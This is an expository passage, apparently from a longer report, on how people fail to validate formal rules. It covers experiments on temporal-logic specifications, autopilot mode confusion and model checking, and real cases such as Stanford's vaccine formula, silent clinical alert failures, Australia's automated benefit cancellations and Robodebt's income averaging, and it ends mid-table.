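Similar difficulties occur outside temporal logic. Software engineers use the Z notation to describe what a program should do before anyone writes it. In *Formal Specification Comprehension*, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) tested 25 students in the last third of a course on Z. Given a short specification and some input, the students chose the right result 83% of the time when the specification contained a single "if A, then B". Rewriting it as "not A, or B", which means the same, made almost no difference (82.5%). When one "if" contained another, only 66% of answers were right.

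In the 1990s, Rick Vinter and colleagues studied computer scientists trained in the specification language Z. According to a summary by Siu and colleagues, participants often relied on habits from everyday language instead of the logic. One habit was matching bias, in which people treat a case as relevant because it shares words with the rule. Participants also reasoned less formally when a specification referred to real things, because they drew on what they knew about those things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly.

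### Judging whether every permitted plan succeeds

People who understand a formula must still judge whether the behaviour it allows is acceptable. The capture-the-flag experiment by Siu and colleagues tested that judgement directly. Each of the 62 adults judged 30 scenarios, each showing a grid with the players' starting positions and a set of STL rules for the blue team. To win, blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Participants answered that every plan the rules allowed would win, that some would lose, or that no plan was possible.

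Suppose a blue player in a game must reach the flag within 20 steps and always stay clear of red players. The player can obey these rules by carrying the flag home, but also by walking to the flag and standing there until the game ends. The rules don't require bringing the flag back, so someone validating them should conclude that some plans that obey them still lose.

Participants got an average of 13.6 out of 30 (45%) right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 10 out of 30. Ho Chit Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rule sets were equivalent to at most a paragraph of text.

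Each participant saw some rule sets as formulas, some as text and some as decision trees. The text version replaced every symbol with English words, put each statement on its own line and indented the nested parts. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, although participants tended to prefer the text. Some found the trees the easiest format and others the hardest. The experiment could have missed a small benefit from text or trees, but it does not support the idea that translating the symbols solves the problem.

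Participants showed a strong affirmation bias. They made most of their mistakes on rule sets that permitted some losing plans, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. They were wrong more often than right on these rule sets, by 1.12 standard deviations, but right more often than wrong on sound ones, by 0.82 standard deviations.

Thirteen participants described themselves as familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include temporal logic. Familiarity correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28). These thirteen were also very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. The other 49 were more confident when they were right, but only by about an eighth of a standard deviation, which is too little to show which of their answers to trust. An organisation may therefore learn little from asking experts how sure they are.

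Siu and colleagues also examined how other researchers support the claim that temporal logic is interpretable. Their database search for work from 2012 to 2022 found 38 publications, 25 of which made this claim. Three of the 25 cited social science research to support their approach, but none built that research into its method. None of the 25 tested whether people other than the authors could interpret the formulas. A formula can have exactly one meaning even when most readers are wrong about what follows from it, and MIT News quotes Siu as saying that researchers confuse precise meaning with interpretability.

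### Building examples before answering

If people fail because they don't think through enough possibilities, making them construct some might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), again including Siu, tested this idea with 55 people in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*. In a simpler game, a blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Participants judged whether each of ten rule sets guaranteed a win, and this time they could answer only yes or no.

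One group only had to answer, while the other two first had to create example plans by moving the player around the grid. They needed three plans that obeyed the rules and won to approve a rule set, or one that obeyed the rules and lost to reject it. For one of these two groups, the software refused any plan that broke the rules, while the other got no feedback.

| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
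|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Build examples, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Build examples, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, and the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers left out four people who had thought aloud and eight who had given up, so each group was small. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the effect of examples with feedback on accuracy was between a loss of 6 percentage points and a gain of 16. The study therefore rules out a dramatic improvement in a single session, but a useful improvement is still possible.

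Without feedback, 34% of the submitted plans broke the rules they were supposed to obey. People who answered correctly were more likely than those who answered incorrectly to have submitted plans that obeyed the rules when the rule set was sound, but less likely when it was faulty. This makes sense because a person can build three valid winning plans for a faulty rule set and then approve it. Some of those who correctly rejected a faulty rule set hadn't found the fault, and supported their answer with a plan that the rules did not allow.

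The average scores of 45% in the earlier experiment and 65% in the later one are not comparable. The earlier experiment offered three answers and the later one only two, so guessing scored higher in the later one. Two of the three answers in the earlier experiment meant that something was wrong with the rules, so a participant who noticed a problem but picked the wrong kind scored nothing. The games also differed, and the later rule sets were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols against 17 to 49. The later study also excluded people who had stopped trying.

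The two studies had different results on affirmation bias. The 2023 study found a large bias, but in the 2024 experiment, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between sound and unsound rule sets. One possible reason is that two of the groups had to build three plans to approve a rule set but only one to reject it, which made approval more work. That cannot explain the result in the group that answered without building plans, but with so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate bias. It is not yet clear how far the bias found in 2023 depends on the task.

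### Why one success is so persuasive

A rule set is sound if every plan that obeys it succeeds. In symbols,

for every plan p: obeys(p) → succeeds(p).

Many people seem to check only whether some plan obeys the rules and succeeds, which is easier than checking whether every plan that obeys the rules succeeds. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Someone who does this will approve every sound rule set that permits a plan and correctly notice when no plan is possible, but will also approve every faulty rule set that allows at least one win. This fits the results, in which accuracy was worst on rule sets that allowed both wins and losses.

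Looking at a few more successes doesn't help much. Suppose 10% of the plans that a rule set allows will lose. The chance that three plans chosen at random all win is still 73% (0.9³), and it is even higher when the person choosing them is trying to win.

The psychologist Peter Wason described a puzzle with the same structure in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to decide which cards one must turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a card with a vowel and an odd number can break the rule. Most people choose E, often together with 4, and overlook 7.

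Reviewing the capture-the-flag rules means testing the statement "if a plan obeys the rules, it wins", so each card has a counterpart:

| Card | Counterpart | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|
| E | a plan that obeys the rules | yes, because it might lose |
| K | a plan that breaks the rules | no, because the statement does not cover it |
| 4 | a plan that wins | no, because it cannot refute the statement |
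| 7 | a plan that loses | yes, because it might obey the rules |

Some people check the rules by collecting winning plans, but these cannot show whether the rules also allow the robot to lose. Others offered a plan that broke the rules as proof of a fault, but such a plan doesn't show what can happen when the robot follows them. One participant in the 2024 study, without any training, looked for ways the robot could lose while following the rules: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If the rules left the robot no way to get tagged, this participant then asked whether it could fail to reach the goal in time.

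The comparison has limits. In Wason's puzzle people can see all the options, while a rule reviewer has to invent the losing plan, which is probably harder. Greenman and colleagues also note that some psychologists use the puzzle to argue that people don't reason by the rules of logic, while others think the result depends on context. People do much better, for instance, when the rule is a minimum drinking age and they have to catch someone breaking it. If the same holds for rule review, asking "how could someone cheat under these rules?" might work better than asking "are these rules correct?"

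Siu and colleagues also looked for affirmation bias in the data from *Little Tricky Logic*. Participants were usually right about whether a sequence obeyed a formula, except in round 4, where the numbers of right and wrong answers did not differ significantly when the sequence broke the formula. Much of this may come from a misunderstanding of "until", although it looks like a general tendency to say yes. Anyone who thinks that the second part of "until" never has to happen will accept sequences that break the formula, and nine of the errors in that round were of this kind.

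### Whether other people would do better

Most participants in both validation experiments were members of the public. That is reasonable for testing whether users of robots can check the rules for themselves, since few of those users will know any logic, but the results are less informative about professional reviewers. Only 13 people in the first experiment and seven in the second rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, and in the second experiment familiarity made no significant difference. These groups are too small to show how well specialists can validate rules, especially as some of these people had probably never practised it. Siu and colleagues point out that specialists often use formulas to prove or learn things by computer and may seldom check one by hand.

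Unfamiliar notation explains part of the difficulty. Some participants complained about the symbols, and the misconceptions about "until" show that even English words can mislead when a formal language gives them a special meaning. But replacing the symbols with text in the first experiment didn't detectably improve accuracy. The notation can be learned, since the well-taught students of 2023 made mistakes in only 2% of their judgements on finite sequences. However, nobody asked them to validate anything, and judging one sequence is like deciding one housing application, so their success doesn't contradict the poor results in the games.

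The stakes were also low. Participants in the first experiment earned $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the best score, and those in the second earned $15 plus $2 per correct answer. A reviewer whose mistake could injure someone has stronger reasons to be careful. But participants who built examples spent about twice as long on the task and scored only slightly higher, so extra effort alone may not be enough. Mistakes carried no penalty in either experiment, and Siu and colleagues suggest testing whether the risk of a loss would change people's behaviour.

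The games were also artificial, and it is hard to say in which direction this distorts the results. An experienced caseworker knows which households tend to cause trouble and might immediately think of the childless tenant with large savings. But Vinter's participants reasoned less logically when specifications referred to familiar things. The games were easier than real work in other ways, since the grid was small, the opponents stood still, and everyone knew exactly what counted as winning. A council may not have decided what it wants for every household, in which case even someone who understood the rules perfectly could not say whether they were right.

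Both validation experiments come from the same laboratory, so the second is not an independent replication. Hurley and colleagues propose testing lawyers, compliance officers, forensic accountants and others whose jobs involve finding cases that satisfy a rule's wording but defeat its purpose. They also suggest longer training, because the studies in which active learning worked best often lasted a semester or more.

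## Trained operators and automation with several modes

Most participants in the validation experiments had never seen the rules before. Airline pilots, by contrast, train on their aircraft's automation, pass a simulator test and then use the system for hundreds of hours, but it still surprises them. The automation is deterministic, so the same inputs in the same circumstances always have the same effect, but those circumstances include the system's stored state, which pilots can easily misjudge.

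### How a mode changes what an action does

A mode is a stored state that changes what an input does. For example, someone who forgets that caps lock is on will press the usual keys and type capitals by mistake. Autopilots have many modes, and some start without the pilot doing anything.

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyses an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. One crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set this altitude as the target, which armed "altitude capture", the function that makes the aircraft level off at the target. While capture is armed, the pilot can change the rate of climb and the aircraft will still level off at 5,000 feet.

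When the aircraft nears its target altitude, the autopilot automatically switches to a mode that levels it off smoothly. This switch also disarms altitude capture, so if the pilot then sets a new rate of climb, the autopilot stops levelling the aircraft off and has no other mode armed to end the climb.

| Position | Autopilot mode | Capture | Effect of setting a new rate of climb |
|---|---|---|---|
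| Well below 5,000 feet | climbing | armed | climbs at the new rate, levels off at 5,000 feet |
| Close to 5,000 feet | levelling off | disarmed | climbs at the new rate, does not level off |

The captain set a faster climb a tenth of a second after the automatic switch. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm", and intervened. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. Capture had armed, but the captain had unknowingly cancelled it by setting the faster climb, which would have been harmless moments earlier.

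According to descriptions quoted by Rosenkrans (2008), "mode confusion" can mean that a crew is wrong about which mode the system is in, or that the crew knows the mode but doesn't fully understand what the system does in it.

A misunderstood mode may have contributed to a fatal crash at Bangalore in 1990. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, explain that a pilot of this type of aircraft could start a mode called "open descent" in three ways, including by selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off at the previous target. The pilot did this within 200 feet of that target, and Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not expect the mode to change. The engines went to idle, and the autopilot put the aircraft into a steep descent to maintain speed. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

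### What pilots knew about their own aircraft

Sarter and Woods studied the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, a computer that can fly a programmed route. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. Of the pilots who replied, 67% agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Experience seemed to help. Among pilots with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft, 67% disagreed that there were modes or features they did not understand, compared with 28% of those with fewer hours.

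Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply. The incidents they described are therefore more informative than the percentages. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. Nine described values that did not carry over from one page of the computer to another. For example, a pilot might reduce the cruising speed without realising that the descent page still contained the old, higher speed, and the aircraft would then accelerate as it began to descend. Another 54 reports concerned data entry rather than modes, often because the airline was using three software versions that required different formats.

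Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots on a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown highly automated aircraft for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more than 14 had difficulty with each of seven less common tasks. The researchers had designed the flight around problems from the survey, so these figures don't show how often pilots have difficulty on ordinary flights.

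The researchers asked the 20 pilots how they would abort a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the thrust levers forward, so a pilot who pulls them back must also disconnect the throttle, or the levers will move forward again. Above 64 knots, pulling them back is enough. Sixteen pilots did not mention disconnecting the throttle. When asked about it directly, three of them realised their mistake, and two were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand. One of the four who answered correctly at first thought disconnecting the throttle was just standard procedure and did not know the reason for it. These were spoken answers, so some pilots might have noticed the levers moving in a real take-off and reacted.

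The pilots also had to explain how to leave the automatic approach mode if air traffic control told them to change heading and altitude. There were three methods, but only three pilots could name them all, and seven knew none. Six pilots thought that pressing the approach button again would work, but it does not once the aircraft has locked onto the landing signals.

Pilots with and without experience differed greatly on only three tasks in the flight. This may be because pilots can work for years with a few familiar methods and never discover what they don't know. After the flight, one participant said, "I never knew that I did not know this."

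### Watching the display without noticing the change

The cockpit display shows which modes are active, so a pilot could in principle notice every change. *What's it doing now* (Mumaw, 2000) describes a study by NASA, Boeing and the University of Illinois that tested whether pilots do. Twenty pilots who flew only the Boeing 747-400 completed a one-hour simulated flight while the researchers recorded their eye movements. At several points, the researchers made the display show a false mode to see if the pilots would notice. Afterwards, the pilots took a test of their understanding of the automation.

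The pilots focused far more on basic flight information than on the mode display. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was active, or notice when a mode changed automatically. Sometimes they looked at the name of a mode without working out what it meant for the aircraft. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* warns, citing Sarter and others (2007), that people can look at an indication without being aware of it or understanding it.

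A second pilot may not notice a change that the first one misses. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, found that when the flying pilot paid less attention to the main flight display and more to the navigation display, the monitoring pilot did the same.

### Why rarely needed conditions disappear

Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods’ Classical Results*, argues that manufacturers make some of these tasks harder by choosing rules that depend on context. To hold the current altitude, a 737 pilot normally presses one button. Once the aircraft is on an automatic approach, getting the same result requires the pilot to disconnect the autopilot, switch off two other devices, reconnect the autopilot and then press the button.

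Javaux measures a task's complexity by the mental resources a person needs to perform it to a given standard. To abort a take-off, the pilot must check the speed, compare it with 64 knots, and remember different procedures for speeds above and below that limit. If the throttle disconnected whenever the pilot pulled the levers back, the pilot would need only one procedure and would not have to compare the speed with a limit.

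The names on the display can make the pilot's work harder. The mode for changing altitude is called "level change" on the control panel but never on the mode display, so the pilot has to infer the mode from other labels. The display can also show "altitude hold" when a different mode, vertical navigation, is still active and has only paused at an intermediate altitude.

Practice can make people forget conditions they rarely need. In *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design* (2000), Crow, Javaux and Rushby assume that training and experience leave pilots with a simplified picture of the system that omits rare mode changes. Javaux developed this idea in *A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems* (2002), which concerns implicit learning, or learning without deliberate study.

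The altitude button shows how this could happen. The full rule is roughly "if the pilot presses the button and the aircraft is not on an automatic approach, hold the altitude". Suppose the aircraft is on an automatic approach only once in every thousand times the button is pressed. A pilot who has forgotten the second condition will still predict the result correctly 99.9% of the time, and will almost never have a reason to relearn it. In daily use, the condition seems redundant, like one that a reviewer could safely delete from a rule set.

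Some forgetting is harmless, so Javaux tried to find out which conditions pilots need to know to fly the Airbus A340 safely. As Crow and colleagues report, seven Airbus instructors and test pilots rated the conditions in 268 possible mode changes from 1 (not at all important) to 4 (very important). For switching on both autopilots, they rated each of the two buttons 3.8 on average and the requirement that the aircraft's nose be within certain angles 1.5. The experts agreed on some mode changes and differed widely on others. They had looked for dangers by recalling incidents and accidents, a method that can easily miss a combination nobody remembers.

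### Comparing the machine with the pilot's beliefs

A computer can search for such combinations if someone writes down how the machine behaves and what a pilot might plausibly believe about it. Rushby did this for the altitude incident.

The first step is to describe the autopilot as a state machine, a list of possible states with rules for moving between them. Rushby's version has four modes and records whether capture is armed. It leaves out the exact altitude and includes only two events, getting near the target and reaching it. The second step is to describe the pilot's belief the same way. In Rushby's model, the pilot believes that arming capture sets a limit on the climb, and that the limit remains until the aircraft reaches the target or the pilot cancels it. This belief is reasonable and simpler than the autopilot.

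Next, the analyst states what it means for the two to agree:

pilot expects the aircraft to level off = (capture is armed or the mode is "levelling off").

A program then runs both descriptions through every possible sequence of events and stops if the two sides of this equation differ. It took 0.24 seconds to find this sequence:

| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture | Will the aircraft level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
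|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | climbing | disarmed | no | no |
| Pilot arms capture | climbing | armed | yes | yes |
| Aircraft nears the target | levelling off | disarmed | yes | yes |
| Pilot sets a rate of climb | climbing | disarmed | **no** | **yes** |

In the third row, the pilot is wrong about how the autopilot works but right about what the aircraft will do. The simplified belief causes trouble only after the next action, so the pilot's error is hard to discover through experience.

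Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the problem by examining a written description of the autopilot by hand. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft is holding the target altitude. When Rushby applied their repair, the program found a new disagreement. If a pilot pressed the altitude hold button during the climb, the repaired autopilot would disarm capture, but the pilot would still expect it armed. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have side effects but had not reported this one.

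Rushby changed that rule back and ran the program again. This time it found that a pilot who cancelled capture while the aircraft was levelling off would expect the climb to continue, but the aircraft would still level off. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the capture button during this manoeuvre, and the program found no further mismatches in the seven states the system could reach. Even in a system this small, each of the first two repairs left a surprise that a person could easily overlook.

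The result depends on the accuracy of the two descriptions. Rushby does not know whether the model matches the real autopilot in every detail, although a crew did experience the first surprise in a simulator. The pilot's belief is also assumed, and the model does not include distraction or difficulty remembering the right procedure.

Crow and colleagues applied the method to an incident that had happened several times on Airbus A320 passenger flights. A pilot descending to land has already set a higher target altitude in case they have to abandon the landing. The pilot then extends the flaps too early, which lowers the maximum permitted speed, so the aircraft is now flying too fast. To protect the aircraft, the autopilot switches to a mode that heads for the target altitude. Because that altitude is above the aircraft, the aircraft starts to climb.

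Each rule has a sensible purpose, but the pilot must combine them to foresee the climb. The researchers described the system with six variables and about ten rules, and required that a descending aircraft never switch to this climbing mode. The program found the sequence that breaks this requirement, and found no problem with an alternative rule that keeps the original mode and reduces the rate of descent. Airbus had already offered airlines this change, so the analysis reconstructed a known fault and its repair.

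Researchers have since used the method on other vehicles. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) looked for situations that could confuse drivers. They found 52 mode changes that broke at least one of their requirements for telling the driver what state the system is in.

### Rules that people write for their own homes

Home automation can have the same kind of hidden state, even when the operator wrote the rules. Suppose a homeowner writes two:

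- When the temperature rises above 25 degrees, turn on the fan.
- When a window opens, turn off the fan.

On Monday, the owner opens a window at ten. The fan starts when the temperature passes 25 degrees at noon, and it is still running at two o'clock. On Tuesday, the temperature passes 25 degrees at noon, the owner opens the window at one, and the fan is off at two. The temperature and the window are the same at two o'clock on both days, but the fan's state depends on which event came last.

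The owner may have meant "run the fan whenever it is hot and the windows are closed". That rule would keep the fan off at two o'clock on both days. The difference between "when it becomes hot" and "while it is hot" is easy to miss, and unlike an airline pilot, the owner has no instructor to point it out.

### Whether displays and training are to blame

This evidence is consistent with the view that the rules are fine and pilots need better displays or training. Sarter and Woods partly support this view. They write that the problems are not inherent in the technology, and they blame both weak feedback and gaps in pilots' knowledge. In their experiment, the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway failed, and the display showed this only by removing some symbols. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display.

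Pilot training emphasises pressing the right buttons over understanding what the automation does, according to a 2014 Flight Safety Foundation report quoted in Air Facts Journal's *On automation and airmanship* (2020). Mumaw, who worked for Boeing, similarly criticised courses for teaching pilots how to use the modes but little about why the modes existed or when to use them. Airlines expected pilots to learn the rest on the job.

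Better displays can help only if people look at them in time. Rushby tested this by adding a forgetful pilot to the model, along with a light that is on whenever capture is armed. In the repaired autopilot, a pilot who checked the light before every action was never surprised. The eye movement study showed that real pilots do not check so consistently. The aircraft in the altitude incident already had an indication that went blank when capture disarmed, but the captain acted a tenth of a second later, too soon to have read it.

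Training has a similar limit if Javaux is right that people forget conditions they rarely need. A course could teach the 64-knot rule, but pilots would probably need to practise it regularly to remember it. Sarter and Woods recommend ongoing training for this reason, and because some pilots could state a fact about the automation but failed to apply it during the flight. Changing a rule, as Airbus did with the A320's speed protection, can remove the need to remember an exception.

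None of these studies varied the rules, displays and training separately, so they can't show how much each contributes. They also don't show what pilots would do with the complete rules in front of them. Pilots learn from manuals, courses and practice, and for the A340 study Javaux used a description of the autopilot reconstructed from its behaviour. Complete written rules might help pilots prepare for unusual situations, but a pilot who has to abort a take-off has no time to read them.

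## Written rules whose effects their owners did not foresee

Hospitals and public agencies, unlike a pilot aborting a take-off, usually have time to read their rules, often months before the rules affect anyone, but the results can still surprise them. In several of the cases below, outsiders could not see the rules, so these systems were less transparent than the housing grant. The owners, however, could see the rules or could have asked the programmers. Some rules had bad effects in combination, some relied on a code or a list that changed, some did not match the law, and one worked exactly as written but was unlawful.

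### A formula that put young doctors last

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California used a formula to decide which staff would get the 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine in its first round of vaccinations. The resulting list included only seven of the hospital's more than 1,300 residents and fellows, doctors in training who were treating many of the COVID-19 patients. *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (Palo Alto Online, 2020) quotes a letter in which the residents and fellows complained that the hospital had selected senior faculty who had worked from home since March.

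The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) describes the vaccine formula, which gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48 based on age, the prevalence of COVID-19 and state guidelines. Employees with the highest scores went first. People over 65 and under 25 got extra priority. Few American doctors finish medical school before 25, so most residents fell between these age groups and did not get the extra priority.

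Jobs and departments also earned points for their COVID-19 figures, such as the percentage of positive tests, according to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*. But residents move between units, and an email obtained by Palo Alto Online says they had no assigned "location" and therefore got zero points. If so, the missing location worked like an unwritten default rule.

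Rules can combine to put a hospital's residents last even though nobody wrote a rule to do that, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose staff get up to 1 point for age and up to 1 point for the infection rate where they work, and those with the most points go first. A 66-year-old who works from home but belongs to a department with a middling infection rate gets 1 point for age and 0.5 for infection rate, for a total of 1.5. A 29-year-old resident who spends every shift in intensive care but belongs to no department gets 0.2 for age and 0 for infection rate. If someone noticed the missing entry and gave the resident the full point for intensive care, the total would rise to 1.2, and the 66-year-old would still go first.

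The result also depended on the number of doses. A department head at Stanford wrote that most residents were among the first 10,000 people in the ranking, but that the leadership "did not recognize that essentially none would fall in the first wave". Someone who could calculate an employee's score would still not know whether that employee was in the top 5,000, because that depends on everyone else's scores.

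The fault became known within days. According to the residents' council, the hospital's leaders knew about it on Tuesday 15 December but went ahead. The chief medical officer declined to comment on that claim, but told The Stanford Daily that the lists were meant for review and people had mistaken them for final ones. The residents protested on Friday, and Stanford changed its approach that evening.

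Residents said they had not known how the hospital was distributing the vaccine. Once a slide showing the formula became public, outsiders could work out what was wrong with it. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, thought it put too much weight on the risk of falling seriously ill and too little on the risk of infection.

In *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020), Harvard epidemiologist Andrew Beam suggests why nobody caught the problem. The developers understood every factor in the formula, so they may have assumed it would give the result they intended. Beam says they could have tested this by asking staff to enter their job, age and level of training, and seeing who ranked highest.

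A committee at the University of California's hospital in San Francisco put everyone who worked in high-risk areas, such as the emergency room, into the same priority group for vaccination, including the cleaners. This was in effect a written rule too, but it had only one condition instead of a scoring formula, so anyone could predict who would benefit. Nurses and medical residents made up just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated there.

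### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Amiodarone is a drug for irregular heartbeat that can damage the thyroid. The medical records system at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had a simple rule that suggested a thyroid test for any patient who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had a thyroid test in the past year. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated what happened to this rule.

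The computer identified amiodarone by the number 40. In November 2009 the hospital's system switched to the number 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old number in their records, so the alert still worked for them. Patients who started the drug later got the new number, so the alert never appeared for them. It wouldn't have appeared in their first year on the drug anyway, so nothing looked different at first. After that, the number of alerts declined only gradually.

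The fault lasted until February 2013, when one of the researchers was demonstrating the system and the alert failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed the fault the next day. The researchers estimated from the trend in the other years that the alert should have appeared 33,293 times during the fault. It appeared 23,519 times, so about 29% of the alerts were missing. The number of patients affected was smaller, because the alert can appear several times for one patient.

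After this discovery, the researchers graphed how often each of the system's 201 active alerts had appeared. One of them, a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children. Staff were supposed to log every change to a rule, but their log had no entries for this one since 2006, and a software fault had spoiled the automatic log. The researchers therefore had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had looked like.

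Someone had added two conditions to an alert for children, apparently by accident, one on the patient's sex and one on whether the patient smoked. Neither condition specified which answers would satisfy it, so the computer treated both as false for every child and the alert could never appear. This lasted 850 days, and the researchers estimated that about 177,000 alerts were missing. Someone later removed the two conditions, again without recording the change.

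Faults that produced too many alerts were found much faster than faults that stopped alerts from appearing, because doctors notice an alert that makes no sense but have little reason to notice that one is missing. After a software upgrade, the system reminded doctors to order a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy, along with many other absurd suggestions, and users complained immediately. They also complained when an alert began recommending aspirin and similar drugs for heart patients who were already taking them. The rule itself was intact, but it relied on a separate service for the list of drugs in that group, and after a restart the service returned an empty list.

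Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered a survey by Wright and colleagues, 27 said their organisations had experienced at least one malfunction like the Boston hospital's. Eighteen reported problems after changes to codes or data fields. The sample was small and self-selected, but *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar patterns across organisations and record systems.

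*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases, all related to how patients take a drug. The lists behind the rules often included routes that don't carry the drug into the whole body, so a skin cream could count as a tablet.

### When the law says "may" and the computer says "must"

In Australia, people who receive unemployment benefits usually have to apply for jobs and attend appointments. Those who repeatedly fail to do so without a reasonable excuse lose one week's payment, then two weeks', and on the third occasion the whole benefit. They must then wait four weeks and apply again.

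Until April 2022, the law required the government to reduce or cancel the payment if a person had persistently failed to meet these obligations without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed the law's "must" to "may". As an if-then rule, the old law had two conditions, persistent failure and no reasonable excuse. The new law added a third, that an official considers the penalty appropriate. For example, someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up in the afternoon might have no reasonable excuse and still not deserve to lose the payment.

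The computer system did not change. When an official recorded a failure without an excuse, the system automatically cancelled the payment without anyone considering whether it should. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that these cancellations, which affected 964 people, were unlawful. All 964 were denied a proper decision, though some might have lost their benefits anyway if an official had considered their circumstances.

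The employment department had written the amendment itself. It believed the new wording would only reflect existing practice, so it planned no changes. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant.

In April 2021, Services Australia, the agency that makes the payments, asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to discuss it. The agency and the department met within days. The department repeated that it did not intend to change any processes, and the agency raised no further concerns.

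Later checks missed the problem too. The department tested its software against its "business rules", its own description of how the system should behave, but could not convince the Commonwealth Ombudsman that these tests also checked the software against the law. Services Australia looked for decisions the law did not support, but its staff believed the law supported automatic cancellation. Such checks can only find where the software differs from what the testers believe.

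Outside lawyers noticed the fault in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department received draft legal advice in March 2024 but didn't pause the cancellations until July. Another 45 people then lost payments automatically under a different section of the law. A Deloitte review finished in June 2025 found a broader mismatch between the system's logic and the policy and law behind it.

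The 2022 law also required the department to establish safeguards for people who use its digital services. The department had still not done so in September 2026, when it consulted the public on a draft, according to DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework*.

Here the software stayed the same while the law changed, but programmers can also get the law wrong from the start. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argues that programmers routinely change the substance of rules when they turn them into code, without meaning to make policy. An altered rule can affect everyone who applies. Citron's main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which handles applications for food assistance, Medicaid and other programmes. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) similarly attributes wrong rules in benefits systems mostly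 to mistakes or inattention.

In Colorado, people had trouble even finding out which rule had produced a decision. According to Citron, the system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step. The State of Colorado's plan to rebuild the system shows that programmers had written the eligibility rules directly into the program, and it proposed moving them into a separate rules engine. Caseworkers could read the law and see the decision, but they could not see the rule the program had used to reach it.

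The system still has problems. County staff may have to go through 80 screens for one moderately complex application, and in 2008 Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million for errors in processing food assistance (Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality, 2026). The repayment doesn't measure the damage from wrongly coded rules, because staff also make mistakes when they copy data between screens.

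Many refused applicants could not have identified the cause themselves. Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the CBMS* (2025) cites a 2023 audit of Medicaid notices, which found that more than 85% of the people refused for not providing information had never been told what information the state needed. The Colorado General Assembly has since ordered the state to replace the technology.

### Averaging a year's income

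Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover benefits that the government thought it had overpaid. It relied on a rule that fits on one line:

assumed income per fortnight = income for the year ÷ 26.

The government pays these benefits fortnightly, based on what a person earned in that fortnight. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* explains that the scheme compared people's averaged income with the income they had reported while on benefits, and based debts on the difference.

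In a simplified example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight. Recipients may earn $100 a fortnight without losing anything, and lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. A student works for 13 fortnights, earning $2,000 in each. The student then studies for the other 13 fortnights of the year, earns nothing, and correctly claims the full benefit.

| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
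|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on the benefit | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Reduction in the benefit | $0 | 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

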